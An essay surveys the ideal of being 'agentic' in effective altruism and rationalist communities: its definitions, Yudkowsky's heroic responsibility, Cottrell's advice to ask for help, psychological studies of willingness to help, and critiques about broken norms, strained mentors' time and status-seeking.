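# The ideal of being "agentic" in effective altruism, and its critics

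## What "agentic" means and how it became a term of praise

People in effective altruism and the rationalist community use "agentic" as a compliment. An agentic person, in their sense, chooses goals deliberately and acts on them without waiting for instructions or permission. Most people who use the word also believe that anyone can learn the habit, so the word comes up often in advice to students and people starting careers.

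Effective altruism is a movement, formed around 2010, whose members try to work out by evidence and argument how their money and careers can do the most good. It overlaps heavily with the slightly older rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, a website that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 for essays on how to think more clearly and act more effectively. Most of the argument about agency took place on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), where members post essays, reply at length and vote on each other's writing. The ideal of being agentic concerns how people behave. Both sites also carry a lot of writing about whether AI systems are agents, and a commenter on an EA Forum question, *What is agency?*, pointed out that the word means something different there.

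### The definitions in use

*Seven ways to become unstoppably agentic* (Cottrell, 2022), posted on the EA Forum, defines agency as "the ability to get what you want across different contexts". Evie Cottrell, then a British student applying to universities, meant "what you want" broadly. Her examples of goals include getting a top grade in maths, no longer waking at four in the morning and having a better relationship with a sibling. For a fuller account, she recommended Nanda's essay *What's Stopping You?*, which appeared on LessWrong in October 2021. Its examples include setting out to make close friends and starting an awkward conversation in order to apologise. The goals in both pieces are personal, whereas the word "agentic" later came to suggest start-ups.

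Cate Hall, a former lawyer and poker player who has written a book on agency, describes it as the determination to make things happen. She has also defined it as seeing and acting on all the degrees of freedom that life offers. Someone whose bold plans keep failing may be agentic by Hall's definition but isn't very agentic by Cottrell's, which requires actually achieving one's goals. The difference affects what people are praised for, because onlookers can see effort long before they can see results.

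In a comment on Cottrell's *Agency needs nuance*, the September 2022 EA Forum essay in which she reconsidered her advice, one reader suggested that an agentic person doesn't assume somebody else will take responsibility for a problem. If the office kitchen has no bin, the agentic colleague asks the office manager to get one, or just orders a cheap one. The commenter applied the same idea to insect welfare. Instead of hoping that society will eventually address the problem, an agentic person would ask what individuals would have to do for that to happen, and consider doing some of it. This definition is mainly about noticing jobs that nobody has taken on, and has little to do with getting what one wants.

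The bin example also illustrates a distinction the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt drew in the comments on *Seven ways to become unstoppably agentic*. He worried that the post presented agency as mainly getting things from other people, and he called that part "social agency". Cottrell adopted the term, defining it as a willingness to make bold social moves, draw on social capital and make trades within one's network. Asking the manager for a bin is a very mild example of social agency, whereas ordering the bin oneself doesn't count. One reader who welcomed the term thought the core of agency is fixing things and thinking for yourself, and isn't social at all.

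LessWrong's *Agency* page, which covers both people and machines, defines agency as acting effectively within an environment to achieve one's goals. On this account, an observer can predict a highly agentic being's actions from its goals, because it will do whatever serves them best. The page contrasts agency with "sphexishness", a word taken from a wasp that repeats a fixed routine whether or not it is working. It also notes that someone may lack agency for outside reasons, like a child whose guardians permit no freedom. Writers of advice tend not to mention that possibility. Cottrell did say that people often discourage agency in minority groups, and that she had once associated it with being bossy, but a reader still objected that toxic workplaces and biased managers make agency harder for some people, whatever their habits.

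### Whether the word implies self-interest

The comments on *Agency needs nuance* also contain the clearest dispute over the word. One commenter, who knew effective altruism mainly from its academic literature, asked what "agency" was supposed to mean. In philosophy, the commenter noted, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is something close to self-determination. Cottrell's first post seemed to use the word differently. It opened with advice to figure out what you need and who can help you get it, and then ask them, which on its face is advice about getting things for oneself. The commenter suspected an unstated argument that self-interest is fine as long as the person pursuing it is virtuous, and compared this with Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy of rational selfishness.

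Several members disagreed. One wrote that agency, like good social skills, can serve any goal, and that altruism depends on which goals a person uses it for. Another admitted to reading Cottrell's tips as advice for altruists because they knew she was one, and Cottrell confirmed that she had been assuming altruistic goals. A third member partly agreed with the criticism, saying that effective altruists and rationalists had "somewhat coopted the term" and added many assumptions about how an agentic person behaves, including a readiness to act in socially weird ways when the net result seems good. By the end, the original reader had counted three definitions in the thread.

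The any-goal reading fits the texts better. Cottrell wrote "whatever they are" of the goals in her definition, and exam grades and better sleep are neither selfish nor altruistic in any interesting sense, though they fit poorly with her remark that she had altruistic goals in mind. But on this reading, calling someone agentic does not imply that they are doing any good, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the word as praise. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral*, a LessWrong post of November 2025, makes the same point about a related idea: a James Bond villain also sets himself an audacious goal that nobody assigned him and pursues it despite society's disapproval.

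In January 2025 the LessWrong user CstineSublime posted "We need a universal definition of 'agency' and related words", which linked to Cottrell's first post. LessWrong shows one comment on it. Still, the definitions roughly agree that agency is a learnable habit of choosing goals deliberately and acting to achieve them without waiting to be told or allowed. People mostly disagree about what else it involves.

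### "Agenty" people and heroic responsibility

The praise goes back at least to the spring of 2011, when LessWrong members were already linking to *The Power of Agency*, a short post by Luke Muehlhauser. He described an idealised agent, who makes the choices that best fulfil explicit desires, given explicit beliefs, and argued that few humans come close. In his view, people's behaviour over days or weeks comes from a jumble of evolved mechanisms poorly suited to their present surroundings. An ideal agent, if one existed, could master fitness, fashion, salesmanship and persuasion and win in every sphere of life. Even a little "agenty-ness", he wrote, will have some lasting effect on history, and his examples included Benjamin Franklin and Bill Clinton. A warier LessWrong post, *Now I appreciate agency*, expressed admiration for people who had pushed a chaotic group project through to the end,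 but warned that a beginner would probably fail immediately.

Muehlhauser's post also met scepticism. One commenter called it wishful thinking, arguing that people who reach the top also lie, cheat and betray, and added that the mind's inconsistencies can save a person from fanaticism. Another asked how anyone could tell which strategy wins when successful schemers have good reason to hide what they did, and nobody in the thread had a good answer.

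Yudkowsky contributed the idea of "heroic responsibility" in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his long serial about a scientifically minded Harry. In chapter 75, Harry and Hermione argue about how to protect some girls from bullies. Hermione would tell Professor McGonagall and let her take care of it. Harry replies that under heroic responsibility, "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". On this view, telling a teacher, following the rules and trying one's best are no excuse if the bullying goes on. LessWrong's *Heroic Responsibility* page defines the term as the responsibility to get the job done no matter what, without shifting any of it onto others. The serial had reached chapter 77 by 9 September 2011, according to *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 9* (2011), so the idea dates from about the same time as Muehlhauser's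 post.

Readers treated Harry's speech as advice for living. In October 2014 Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a nurse who posted as Swimmer963, opened a LessWrong discussion of it that drew more than 200 comments. Much of the argument was about nurses who doubt a doctor's diagnosis. Critics said that taking heroic responsibility means assuming nobody else can do their job, and that if a whole hospital staff did this, they would get in each other's way and burn out within a year. They also said that the doctor usually knows more. Defenders answered that a person can hand over a task while still answering for the outcome, and that institutions and powerful people are resources to use like any others.

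One critic said Harry should have told McGonagall about the bullying, watched whether it stopped, and escalated if it didn't. A defender replied that this was an excellent example of heroic responsibility, since ordinary responsibility ends with telling McGonagall. They agreed about what Harry should have done, so their dispute was over the slogan. The critic, who has an anxiety disorder, argued that anxious people hear "it's always your fault" as an order to blame themselves for everything, that others think it means they should fix the problem alone, and that neither group calmly looks for the best plan. Dixon-Luinenburg wrote that the concept had become part of her values whether she liked it or not, and that she would probably leave nursing.

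John Wentworth's post *Heroic Responsibility* revived the discussion in November 2025, using the owner of a car dealership as its example. Commenters objected that an owner is responsible for the business anyway. One of them suggested E. D. Morel as a better example. Morel worked for a shipping company in the 1890s and noticed that it sent guns and manacles to the Congo and brought rubber back. Although investigating this wasn't part of his job, he worked out that people in the Congo were being robbed at gunpoint, and he made it his mission to stop the abuses. Another commenter said that the dealership owner was showing ordinary "high-agency behavior", and that heroic responsibility also means keeping it up until the job is done or until one has properly judged that it's time to give up.

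Somebody then asked whether heroic responsibility makes each person responsible for all of the world's countless problems that nobody is going to solve. Wentworth's defenders said it doesn't, because a person decides to take on a particular problem and is then responsible for every part of it. This is a sensible position, but I doubt it is what Harry meant by heroic responsibility.

Harry's speech doesn't allow for opting out of heroic responsibility. One commenter described a friendship in which the other person threatened suicide and blamed him for not helping enough. He found heroic responsibility "immensely toxic" there, and got out only by insisting that the final responsibility was not his. When someone suggested that responsibility isn't heroic if another person pushes it onto you, the reply was that Harry's own words rule out that excuse and every other. The reply is right about the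 text of the chapter. The limited, self-chosen version is a necessary later revision.

Some effective altruists worry more about people taking too little responsibility than too much. In the comments on the EA Forum post *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, one member argued that such people have probably caused far more harm, which is harder to see because it comes from inaction. That may well be true of the world at large, but it is a weaker guide to what a community of unusually conscientious people should tell its members.

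### The summer programme and the posts of 2022

By 2021 agency was being taught. That year Cottrell attended the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), a camp for teenagers where it was a core theme. As she recalls in *Agency needs nuance*, a common joke was to yell "AGENCY!" whenever anyone did something weird or bold, such as jumping in a river at night, giving an impromptu talk, asking for more food at dinner or seeking out an instructor for a one-to-one conversation. People yelled it both for acts that served a goal and for acts that were merely bold.

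Cottrell says the camp helped her. Before it, she had worried that others would think her entitled if she asked for anything. But a commenter writing as one of the organisers said that ESPR 2021 "went a little too hard on agency" and blamed that year's mix of instructors and students. The commenter added that the programme tries to promote agency and wisdom equally.

Her first post appeared on the EA Forum on 18 June 2022 and on LessWrong eight days later. In it, she reassured nervous readers that effective altruists "really love agency" and would probably be impressed by a request for help. By September, she had reservations about her own advice and thought agency had become both a status symbol and an unquestionable good in these circles. This is one participant's impression, but the organiser's remark is consistent with it.

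### Ask culture and guess culture

How people react to a request for help depends on their idea of good manners. Members of both communities often discuss this using two terms from a 2007 web comment by Andrea Donderi. She was replying to a man who had asked how he and his wife could politely turn down someone who wanted to stay in their apartment. Her explanation, which Drum (2010) quotes in *Askers vs Guessers*, was that two sets of manners had conflicted. In ask culture, people grow up believing that they may ask for anything, accepting that the answer may be no. In guess culture, people avoid making a request unless they are fairly sure of a yes. They put out feelers instead, and if they do it well, the other person makes an offer without being asked.

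*Ask Culture vs Guess Culture*, by Wei, reproduces a longer extract from Donderi's comment, which describes how each side misreads the other: guessers find an asker's unwelcome request presumptuous and feel angry or manipulated, while askers find guessers inconsistent and passive-aggressive. The scheme is folk sociology, and Donderi offered no data for it. Drum, a self-described guesser who would rather be an asker, doubted that askers are really untroubled by refusals.

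Even so, the distinction reveals an assumption behind social agency, that a refusal is a minor matter. This is true among askers, so Cottrell's advice from June 2022, "If you don't ask, the answer is always no", is sound for them. But even being asked may be an imposition on a guesser, because it forces them either to agree or to refuse, which they find unpleasant. Cottrell said she had become more and more "ask culture" over the year after the camp, until an acquaintance told her that she was terrible at guess culture.

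### "High agency" in the technology industry

A similar ideal has spread through the technology industry under the name "high agency", often with the slogan "you can just do things". *Agents and Agency*, a personal web page, excerpts an article that describes the trend. According to the article, interviewers ask job candidates whether they are "agentic" (good) or "mimetic" (bad). Users of the social network X debate whether its owner, Elon Musk, is "the most agentic person alive", and one user wants a suitably agentic assistant to book medical appointments. The article links the trend to the industry's current work on AI agents and to a much older dream of the visionary who breaks the rules.

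These anecdotes don't establish how common the usage is or whether the industry got it from LessWrong. Borrowing is plausible, since many rationalists work in technology, but "high agency" could as easily have developed independently. By 2026 the ideal had attracted criticism in the press, but it was still in fashion on LessWrong. In February of that year, a member asked for resources in a post called *What's the concrete plan to become an incredibly agentic person?* The member had read Cottrell's seven pieces of advice and found them too broad to act on.

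## The case for asking, trying and not waiting for permission

Advocates of agency believe that most people ask for too little, try too few things and imagine rules that don't exist. If they're right, someone who asks and tries a bit more will benefit overall, because most failures do little harm and the occasional success helps a lot. The advice in *Seven ways to become unstoppably agentic* depends on claims about how opportunities arise, and psychologists have tested one of them extensively.

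### The seven pieces of advice

Cottrell supports her advice to ask for help with an example from her own studies. While teaching herself for her A-levels, the British school-leaving exams, she contacted an effective altruist she had never met to talk about why she was finding it so hard. After they had a call, she checked that he didn't mind and began sending him her daily plan. She calls these check-ins the best thing that could have happened to her A-levels. She suggests that nervous askers say openly that they are practising asking for favours and will be fine with a no. She recommends asking "dumb questions" for a similar reason. The asker may look stupid for a moment, but often nobody else in the room had understood either.

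Anyone who asks often will be refused often, so Cottrell also advises learning to enjoy rejection. She records her rejections in a Google doc and tries to get as many as she can. Readers can compete with a friend or stranger by sharing a document, agreeing on what counts as a rejection and giving a prize to whoever has the most by a set date. She reasons that someone who gets everything they apply for hasn't found out how much more they could have got. Practice also makes rejection hurt less, which makes it easier to ask again.

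Cottrell advises people to post on Twitter, email strangers and increase their "surface area for serendipity". Nobody can predict which conversation will change their life, but people who share their work and write to strangers will have more of the conversations that might. She credits one Twitter message with speeding up her life by one to three years and stopping her from applying to study medicine.

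She also thinks people consider too few options. When her school gave pupils time off for work experience, she asked herself what the most ambitious version would be. She was sixteen. After writing to tens of strangers, she ended up at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. (One reader recalled spending the equivalent weeks painting lines on country roads.)

Cottrell also advises seeking forgiveness rather than permission. She argues that people assume they need permission to register a business, apply for a grant or start a project, when often they don't. She limits the advice to things that do no harm, and mostly to dealings with schools, universities and other bureaucracies. She says she doesn't endorse it between individuals, whose boundaries people should respect. But an institution's rules often protect particular people, so the distinction between institutions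 and individuals is less clear than it sounds.

### What a request is worth

A hypothetical example shows why asking looks so attractive. Suppose a student spends 15 minutes writing to a researcher for help that would save the student 20 hours, and there is a 10% chance that the researcher agrees. The researcher spends 5 minutes reading the message and, if they agree, another hour helping.

- Expected gain: 10% of 20 hours = 2 hours
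- Expected cost to both: 15 minutes + 5 minutes + 10% of 60 minutes = 26 minutes

Together they gain a net 94 minutes on average. Counting only the student's own time, the request is worth making if its chance of success is above 1.25%.

However, the student gets all of the gain. On average the student is 1 hour 45 minutes better off and the researcher is 11 minutes worse off, apart from any pleasure in helping. If an hour of the researcher's time is worth more than about nine and a half hours of the student's, the request does more harm than good. The calculation also covers only one request, and critics worry about everybody writing to the same few people. Even so, Cotton-Barratt, who was uneasy about the post, thought that many people ask for favours much less than would be best for everyone.

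The answer is also sensitive to the 10%. People often hold back because they expect a no, so it matters whether they are right.

### How willing people are to help

*If you need help, just ask* (2008) reports six studies by Francis Flynn, who studies organisational behaviour at Stanford, and the psychologist Vanessa Lake (later Vanessa Bohns). In the early studies, participants guessed how many strangers on a campus they would have to ask before a certain number said yes, then went and asked. They asked strangers to lend them a phone, help with a questionnaire, or walk with them for at least two blocks towards the gym. According to Stanford GSB's *Francis Flynn* (2008), they overestimated the number of people they would need to ask by 50%. Volunteers raising money for a leukaemia charity also overestimated how many people they would need to ask, and underestimated the average donation by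 $17.

Bohns later reviewed this research in *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others*. By then participants had approached more than 14,000 strangers, and on average they had underestimated agreement by 48%. Bohns and Flynn (2013) say in *Underestimating Our Influence over Others at Work* that people were twice as likely to agree as the 2008 participants expected. These summaries don't quite match the earlier example, because someone who expects to need 15 people when 10 would do has underestimated the chance of a yes by only a third. But in each case, participants underestimated how likely people were to agree.

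Flynn and Lake's explanation is that askers overlook how awkward it is to refuse. Saying no makes people look bad, to themselves as well as to others, but askers are thinking about how much trouble the favour would be. In one study, participants expected to get more questionnaires filled in by handing people a flyer containing the request than by asking outright. They were wrong, which Lake attributed to how very awkward it is to refuse a direct question.

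This support for Cottrell's advice is uncomfortable, because if people agree to avoid the embarrassment of saying no, part of the asker's success comes from pressure, and guessers are right to resent it. Bohns and Flynn describe a later experiment in which participants asked others to vandalise a library book. More people agreed than the askers had predicted, and many agreed under protest because they felt unable to refuse.

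In *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, Zhao and Epley offer a kinder explanation, that people want to help more than askers realise. They ran six experiments with 2,118 people in the United States. In one, 201 visitors to a public park imagined either asking to borrow a stranger's phone or being the stranger. Those who imagined asking rated the stranger's willingness to help at 5.2 out of 10, while those who imagined being asked rated their own at 6.7. The askers also expected the favour to be more of a nuisance than the strangers did (4.0 against 2.2). But the two groups gave almost the same rating for how uncomfortable it would be to refuse, which is hard to reconcile with Flynn and Lake's account. Askers also underestimated willingness when they made real requests.

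Helpers like to think of themselves as generous, even in an anonymous survey, so these results don't rule out that they felt pressured to help. People probably agree more out of goodwill when someone needs a phone, and more out of embarrassment when someone wants a book defaced. This is a reason to ask for things the other person would be glad to give, and to make it easy to say no.

The results also depend a lot on how people ask. In *Ask in Person*, Roghanizad and Bohns (2016) had 45 students each ask ten strangers to complete a 44-item personality questionnaire, either face to face on campus or by email. Both groups expected about the same success. Those asking in person did better than they expected, but those using email got about four yeses from 190 messages. A second study, in which strangers who had agreed to a paid questionnaire could also edit a document for free, found the same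 pattern, but weaker. People trusted the emailers less, which the emailers had not expected.

Newark, Flynn and Bohns (2014), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, studied what happens after a refusal. Nineteen Stanford students each asked 15 passers-by to fill in a one-page questionnaire and then, whatever the answer, to post a letter at a nearby post office. The students accurately predicted the response to the first request, so people don't always underestimate how willing others are to help. But they were far too pessimistic about whether people who had refused the first request would agree to the second.

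| Request | Predicted to agree | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, in person | 51% | 72% |
| Questionnaire, by email | 55% | 2% |
| Free editing, in person | 63% | 78% |
| Free editing, by email | 59% | 35% |
| One-page questionnaire, in person | 34% | 33% |
| Posting a letter, after refusing the questionnaire | 18% | 43% |

The medium of a request also affects how friends respond. Carrier Management (2021) describes experiments in which 490 people asked 1,490 others for help with proofreading. *Ask for help face-to-face, not via phone or email* (Reynolds, 2022) explains that participants asked their own friends. Asking in person worked best, and email did worse than audio or video calls, by more than the askers expected.

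So the best-known evidence for asking is weak evidence for cold emails, which are a large part of Cottrell's advice. With a 2% chance of a yes, the student's request in the invented example would gain about 25 minutes on average for a combined 21 minutes spent, which is barely worth the trouble. A good cold email should do better because, unlike a personality questionnaire, it gives the recipient a reason to care. We can only guess how much better, and the email experiments suggest that senders will guess too high.

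### Why people hold back

Nanda thinks people mostly follow defaults, meaning whatever their friends, family or profession treat as normal. He had long planned to stay at university for a fourth year, as most of his friends were doing, and then perhaps take a PhD or a job in finance. Instead he did three AI alignment research internships in a row. He found the choice surprisingly hard, and thinks doing nothing feels safe partly because nobody can blame you for it. He separates defaults from real constraints such as money, energy and health, which don't go away when a person notices them.

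Nanda thinks conventional choices can be agentic, as when a student works hard for exams because they need good grades for a job they want. He sees far more agency in a socially anxious introvert throwing a party than in an extrovert who does it every weekend. He mainly recommends practising on small things. The most debatable part of his advice is to get used to acting before learning to pick out the actions most worth taking, an order he finds easier. He also warns that some people are already too agentic and that leaving the default path makes very bad outcomes more likely, as when someone tries a lot of drugs without knowing how to do it safely.

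Yudkowsky puts more weight on fear. He uses the term "anxious underconfidence" for a fear of failing that is out of proportion to the consequences. One person he advised liked physics but had chosen nursing because success at it felt certain. Another, who hoped to found a start-up, was considering practicing programming for three months before trying an interview. Yudkowsky suggested trying one interview to see how it went. He sees a telltale sign of anxious underconfidence when people don't test their belief that they will fail, even though a test would be easy and harmless.

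Yudkowsky estimates that 90% of his recent in-person advice has been to aim higher and perhaps 10% to beware of overconfidence. People who talk to him about their careers aren't a random sample, so the ratio is weak evidence of what advice other people need. But running a small test is good advice either way, because it will also correct overconfident people.

Another explanation is upbringing. *Cultivating And Destroying Agency* (2022), a LessWrong essay, describes many students at the writer's selective American high school as "kids who had the agency burned out of them". Some had parents who read their texts, tracked their phones and punished every departure from the rules, so pleasing their parents was the only strategy that worked. The essay recommends giving young people choices and open-ended tasks. One example, from Charles Duhigg's book *Smarter Faster Better*, is a group of US Marine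 recruits who had to clean a mess hall without instructions. They took three and a half hours and covered the floor in suds, and afterwards the drill instructor praised the shyest recruit for deciding where the ketchup should go.

The essay is one person's view of a few schools. It treats agency as the same thing as an internal locus of control, the belief that one's own actions determine what happens, but someone can hold that belief and still do very little. The author also says that people become more agentic when bold actions succeed, and their examples include a fifteenfold return on shares during the GameStop frenzy of 2021. Such a success will build confidence whether or not it came from good judgement.

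In *How to be more agentic*, Hall (2024) adds an argument from competition. She looks for "real edges", useful things that other people avoid because they are annoying or unpleasant. When she played poker, professionals spent long hours searching for tiny mathematical advantages with computer models, but almost entirely ignored opponents' physical behaviour. She and two friends studied this behaviour obsessively and got unusually good results.

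Hall sees a willingness to hear no as a similar advantage, and thinks people early in their careers should aim to get rejected from most of the jobs they apply for. She once wrote to someone offering to run their organisation and got no reply, but a similar pitch to another person led the two of them to start a new organisation together. Nearly all of her most fruitful recent collaborations came from meetings she had booked almost at random. She also recommends collecting anonymous feedback and putting up with being visibly bad at new things. She warns against overwork, because burnout makes her start looking for reasons why ideas won't work.

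Her book on the same subject, *You Can Just Do Things*, written with Sasha Chapin, came out in July 2026. A sympathetic review, *high agency is high variance*, argues that people often say someone can't do something when that person just doesn't want to. Hall's career shows that bold requests and random meetings can work very well. The review's title is also a fair caution about that evidence, since people for whom such efforts led nowhere rarely write books about them.

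### When rejections are a warning

A commenter on Cottrell's post agreed that never getting rejected is a sign of too much caution, but argued that someone who gets rejected much more often than similar people should change strategy instead of trying harder. The commenter gave the example of applying to twenty colleges and getting into none. Cottrell had just been rejected by nearly every US college she applied to, and wrote that it "sucked" but she felt it was making her stronger.

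Whether a run of rejections is bad news depends on how likely each application was to succeed. If each has an independent 10% chance, twenty rejections in a row will happen about 12% of the time, so they are no cause for alarm. They will happen less than once in a thousand times if each application should have had a 30% chance, and in that case the applicant has probably misjudged something. Both runs earn the same score in the rejection game. The game also encourages Goodharting, or chasing a measure until it no longer tracks what it was meant to measure, because the quickest way to win is to send hopeless applications.

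Cottrell says she wants rejections to update her picture of the world. It would help if she also recorded in her document, before sending each request, her estimated chance of a yes. Someone who kept being rejected after estimating a 30% chance each time would then have a reason to ask what is wrong with the applications, while still getting used to hearing no.

### Who pays more for boldness

The other objection is that boldness has worse consequences for some people than for others. Cottrell once thought of agency as bossy, and believes many women share the experience. Her evidence is mostly her own life, plus an article she admits isn't very rigorous. The help-seeking experiments can't settle this, because they recorded whether strangers said yes, not what they later thought of the asker. A professor or manager may remember a request they found pushy long after a passer-by would have forgotten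 it.

In the invented example, the student gains 1 hour 45 minutes on average by writing to the researcher. Suppose a woman who sends the message risks seeming pushy, and the expected damage to her prospects outweighs that gain. Then she shouldn't send it, even though a man who faces no such penalty should. An adviser who sees only her reluctance might mistake her correct reading of the situation for anxious underconfidence. Yudkowsky says his ratio of encouragement to caution is the same for women and men, but that ratio concerns how people judge their own chances, not how others will treat them.

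The high-school essay gives an extreme example, a friend of the author whose parents won't let her spend time with the opposite sex, go to college in another state or move out before she marries. If she resists, they will make the conditions worse. She knows the consequences of acting without permission better than anyone advising her does, and going along with her parents may be her best plan until she has somewhere else to live.

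## The case against: broken norms, used-up time and status

Owen Cotton-Barratt thanked Cottrell for writing her seven pieces of advice, then downvoted the post on the EA Forum. He liked several of her points, but he expected the post to put off the people who most needed the advice and excite people who needed to hear the opposite. He therefore preferred it as something to send to particular people rather than as a statement of what effective altruism stands for.

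He also wasn't sure he wanted more social agency in society at large, and he worried about people acquiring it without being grounded. Cottrell replied that society rewards domineering people whether or not it should, so effective altruists should at least be domineering towards outsiders, for instance when competing for internships. Cotton-Barratt answered that the harms of such a culture are harder to spell out than the benefits, but may still be significant. He also doubted that the behaviour would affect only outsiders, because many of the applicants competing to work with a professor linked to effective altruism will be effective altruists too. He wanted people to feel some sadness about having to behave like this. Otherwise, he thought, conscientious people would notice the attitude and decide that the movement wasn't for them.

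By September, Cottrell agreed with much of this. In *Agency needs nuance* she quoted his comments at length and withdrew her remark about outsiders, which now seemed selfish to her. She added that if enough people followed that strategy, it would use up all the resources. She still thought that most people ask for too little help, and that her warnings applied to a minority.

### Discomfort and lost trust

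People often feel uneasy before they break a social norm, and advocates of agency tend to treat the feeling as an obstacle. After the summer camp, whenever Cottrell suspected that she was overstepping or making it harder for others to join a conversation, she suppressed the thought by remembering an instructor yelling "AGENCY!" She later decided that such thoughts had been useful because they prompted her to consider the comfort of the people around her.

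Her main example of the downside is a decision to stay home from school for several weeks to study for a university entrance exam. The school heard that she was unwell, but her teachers doubted it. She thinks the time at home improved her result and she doesn't regret taking it, but it used up trust she had built over years and made school much more unpleasant afterwards.

One commenter thought Cottrell had been completely right. The commenter argued that her absence had harmed nobody, and that the sting of a scolding is left over from life in small tribes, where two angry people out of a hundred were a real danger. Cottrell agreed that nobody was harmed but still considered her teachers' lower opinion of her a major downside. Another commenter took the opposite view and cited Chesterton's fence, the principle that you shouldn't remove a fence until you know why someone put it up. This commenter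 asked why everybody doesn't already practise agency if it is so good.

Fear is one answer to that question, and Hall's poker career suggests that people leave useful things undone because they are unpleasant. So the fence argument is a reason to find out what a norm is for, and some norms will turn out to have very little purpose. The school example involves at least two norms. The rule that pupils must attend sessions they don't need is weak, but teachers have good reason to care whether they can believe what they hear about an absence. Cottrell wondered whether she should have told the school the real reason, though she doubted that would have gone better.

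The other reply is that most people are too timid, so a general push towards boldness will help more people than it harms. Cotton-Barratt accepted the premise. But the people who take advice are not a random sample of those who could benefit from it. Hall herself says in an interview (Greenberg 2026, *The good advice you least want*) that people choose self-help books that flatter the strengths they already have. If she's right, readers of advice on agency will include too many people who are already bold.

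### Refusing takes effort, and attention runs out

Cottrell used to treat other people's time as a free market, a model she now thinks is flawed. She assumed she could ask anyone for anything, because they would say no if it wasn't worth it, and email anyone, because they would ignore the message if they didn't want to answer.

Some people find it hard to say no. When Cottrell asked around, her close friends were happy with how she made requests, but someone who knew her less well had sometimes struggled to refuse her. In the help-seeking experiments, too, strangers seem to have agreed partly because refusing was awkward. Cottrell now pays attention to tone of voice and body language when she asks for something. If she thinks someone would find it hard to refuse, she asks less often and gives them time to decide.

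Mentors would run out of time even if refusing requests took no effort. Suppose a mentor sets aside 5 hours a month for people who want advice, which is enough for ten half-hour calls. If there are 40 such people for every mentor, and each of them writes to four mentors a month, each mentor receives 160 emails. Reading them at 2 minutes each takes 5 hours and 20 minutes, which leaves no time for calls.

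A commenter on Cottrell's first post tried to work out how much asking would be about right by imagining everyone doing the same. The commenter's guess was that people should ask friends, colleagues and acquaintances for help a few times a week, and senior people they don't know a few times a year. Pressed on what "a few" meant, the commenter said 3 to 15, then considered 3 to 30. In the invented example, these rates would make a large difference:

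| Emails each person sends to mentors in a year | Emails each mentor gets in a month | Time spent reading | Calls there is still time for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 20 minutes | 9 |
| 15 | 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 6 |
| 30 | 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 3 |
| 48 | 160 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 0 |

People seeking advice get the most calls as a group when they all write rarely, but each of them has a reason to write more. At 30 emails a year, an email has a 3% chance of leading to a call, which is above the 1.25% at which the student in the earlier example broke even.

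Real mentors would skim their messages, or answer only people they had heard of. Cottrell suspected that people inundated with requests would raise their bar for saying yes. This protects the mentors, but it's hard on newcomers without connections, who have the most to gain from writing to strangers.

Another commenter objected that the right amount of asking depends heavily on context. The commenter who proposed the rates worried that without numbers, shy people would assume they already ask enough and pushy people would assume they should ask more. The same commenter suggested that recipients favour people who seem to ask rarely, but admitted that this is hard to judge from a cold email.

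A reader of Cottrell's second essay pointed out that recipients of a request don't know whether they would be the first person to help or the tenth. Cottrell suggested that the message say how many other people the sender has asked. The reader had received a request the night before from someone who said they were asking three people, and was glad to know. The extra sentence doesn't reduce the number of emails, but it makes it easier to refuse with a clear conscience.

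### Looking agentic

Once a community praises agency, its members have a reason to look agentic. Cottrell thought that effective altruists were rewarding people for being confident go-getters, taking up space and making lots of requests. She describes a caricature who founds a start-up, sends an absurd number of cold emails, writes lots of blog posts and trusts their own view over everyone else's. Some people would do best to study hard in their room, but nobody praises them for agency when they read a textbook, so they may organise an event instead. This is Goodharting again, on a larger scale than in the rejection game because people are seeking others' admiration.

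A commenter on the first post gave examples of too much agency, such as starting a company without checking the competition, or a charitable project without checking whether someone has already done it. Both skip dull work that nobody sees. Cottrell also noticed that relying on social agency had made her worse at solving problems by herself. When her bicycle chain came off, she barely considered putting it back on herself, and a man on the street did it for her.

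Several readers didn't recognise the problem. One had never associated agency with dominating people or taking up their time, and took it to mean asking "if not you, then who?" Another thought that effective altruists are unusually good at encouraging each other to try things, and that working out goals with like-minded people should make Goodharting less likely. That depends on the people, because a group can talk someone out of a pointless project but can also be the audience it is meant to impress.

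Hall also thinks that copying a tech founder's playbook is unlikely to be a real exercise of agency. She told the magazine *Asterisk* that AI safety has its own scripts, which look radical from outside but are "just the way that things are done" within the community. She said people who follow them can easily believe they are being creative, but added that she wasn't indicting the field.

Sam Kriss was harsher about the technology industry in an essay for *Harper's* that followed a few young people in San Francisco. He concluded that being agentic has less to do with productivity than with "constantly chasing attention online", according to *Are You 'Agentic' Enough for the AI Era?* (Zeff, 2026). A journalist looking for striking characters will find people who chase attention, so the essay can't show how common they are.

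As a remedy, Cottrell insists that agency means acting intentionally, so taking steps to get enough sleep or call her mother regularly is as agentic as writing to a potential mentor. This fits her original definition but doesn't solve the problem, because other people can't see intentions.

### People who don't want to be heroes

A culture that admires heroes can also drive away people who don't want to be heroes. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, the nurse who had started the LessWrong discussion of heroic responsibility, made this argument a few months later in a post about sidekicks. She had spent years feeling out of place among rationalists because she wasn't ambitious and didn't want to be. People kept trying to change her, and she had thought about leaving. She identified with Samwise, who helps Frodo on his mission in *The Lord of the Rings*, and argued that the world has an even greater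 shortage of capable sidekicks than of heroes.

The post resonated with many readers. Dixon-Luinenburg reported that most of the people who thanked her privately were men, although everyone who said publicly that they felt the same way was a woman. She said Yudkowsky had told her that he valued the sidekick's role and regretted it if he had made sidekicks feel undervalued. Another reader said they were crushing themselves with heroic responsibility, which made them less effective, and would rather change their goals than go on suffering.

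Some critics objected to Dixon-Luinenburg's embrace of the sidekick role. One feared that self-described heroes would exploit self-described sidekicks. Another thought it healthy to work as an assistant and go home at six, but unhealthy to make being an assistant your identity. She replied that she craved being useful and that, in her limited experience, leaders were more often afraid of pushing their sidekicks too far.

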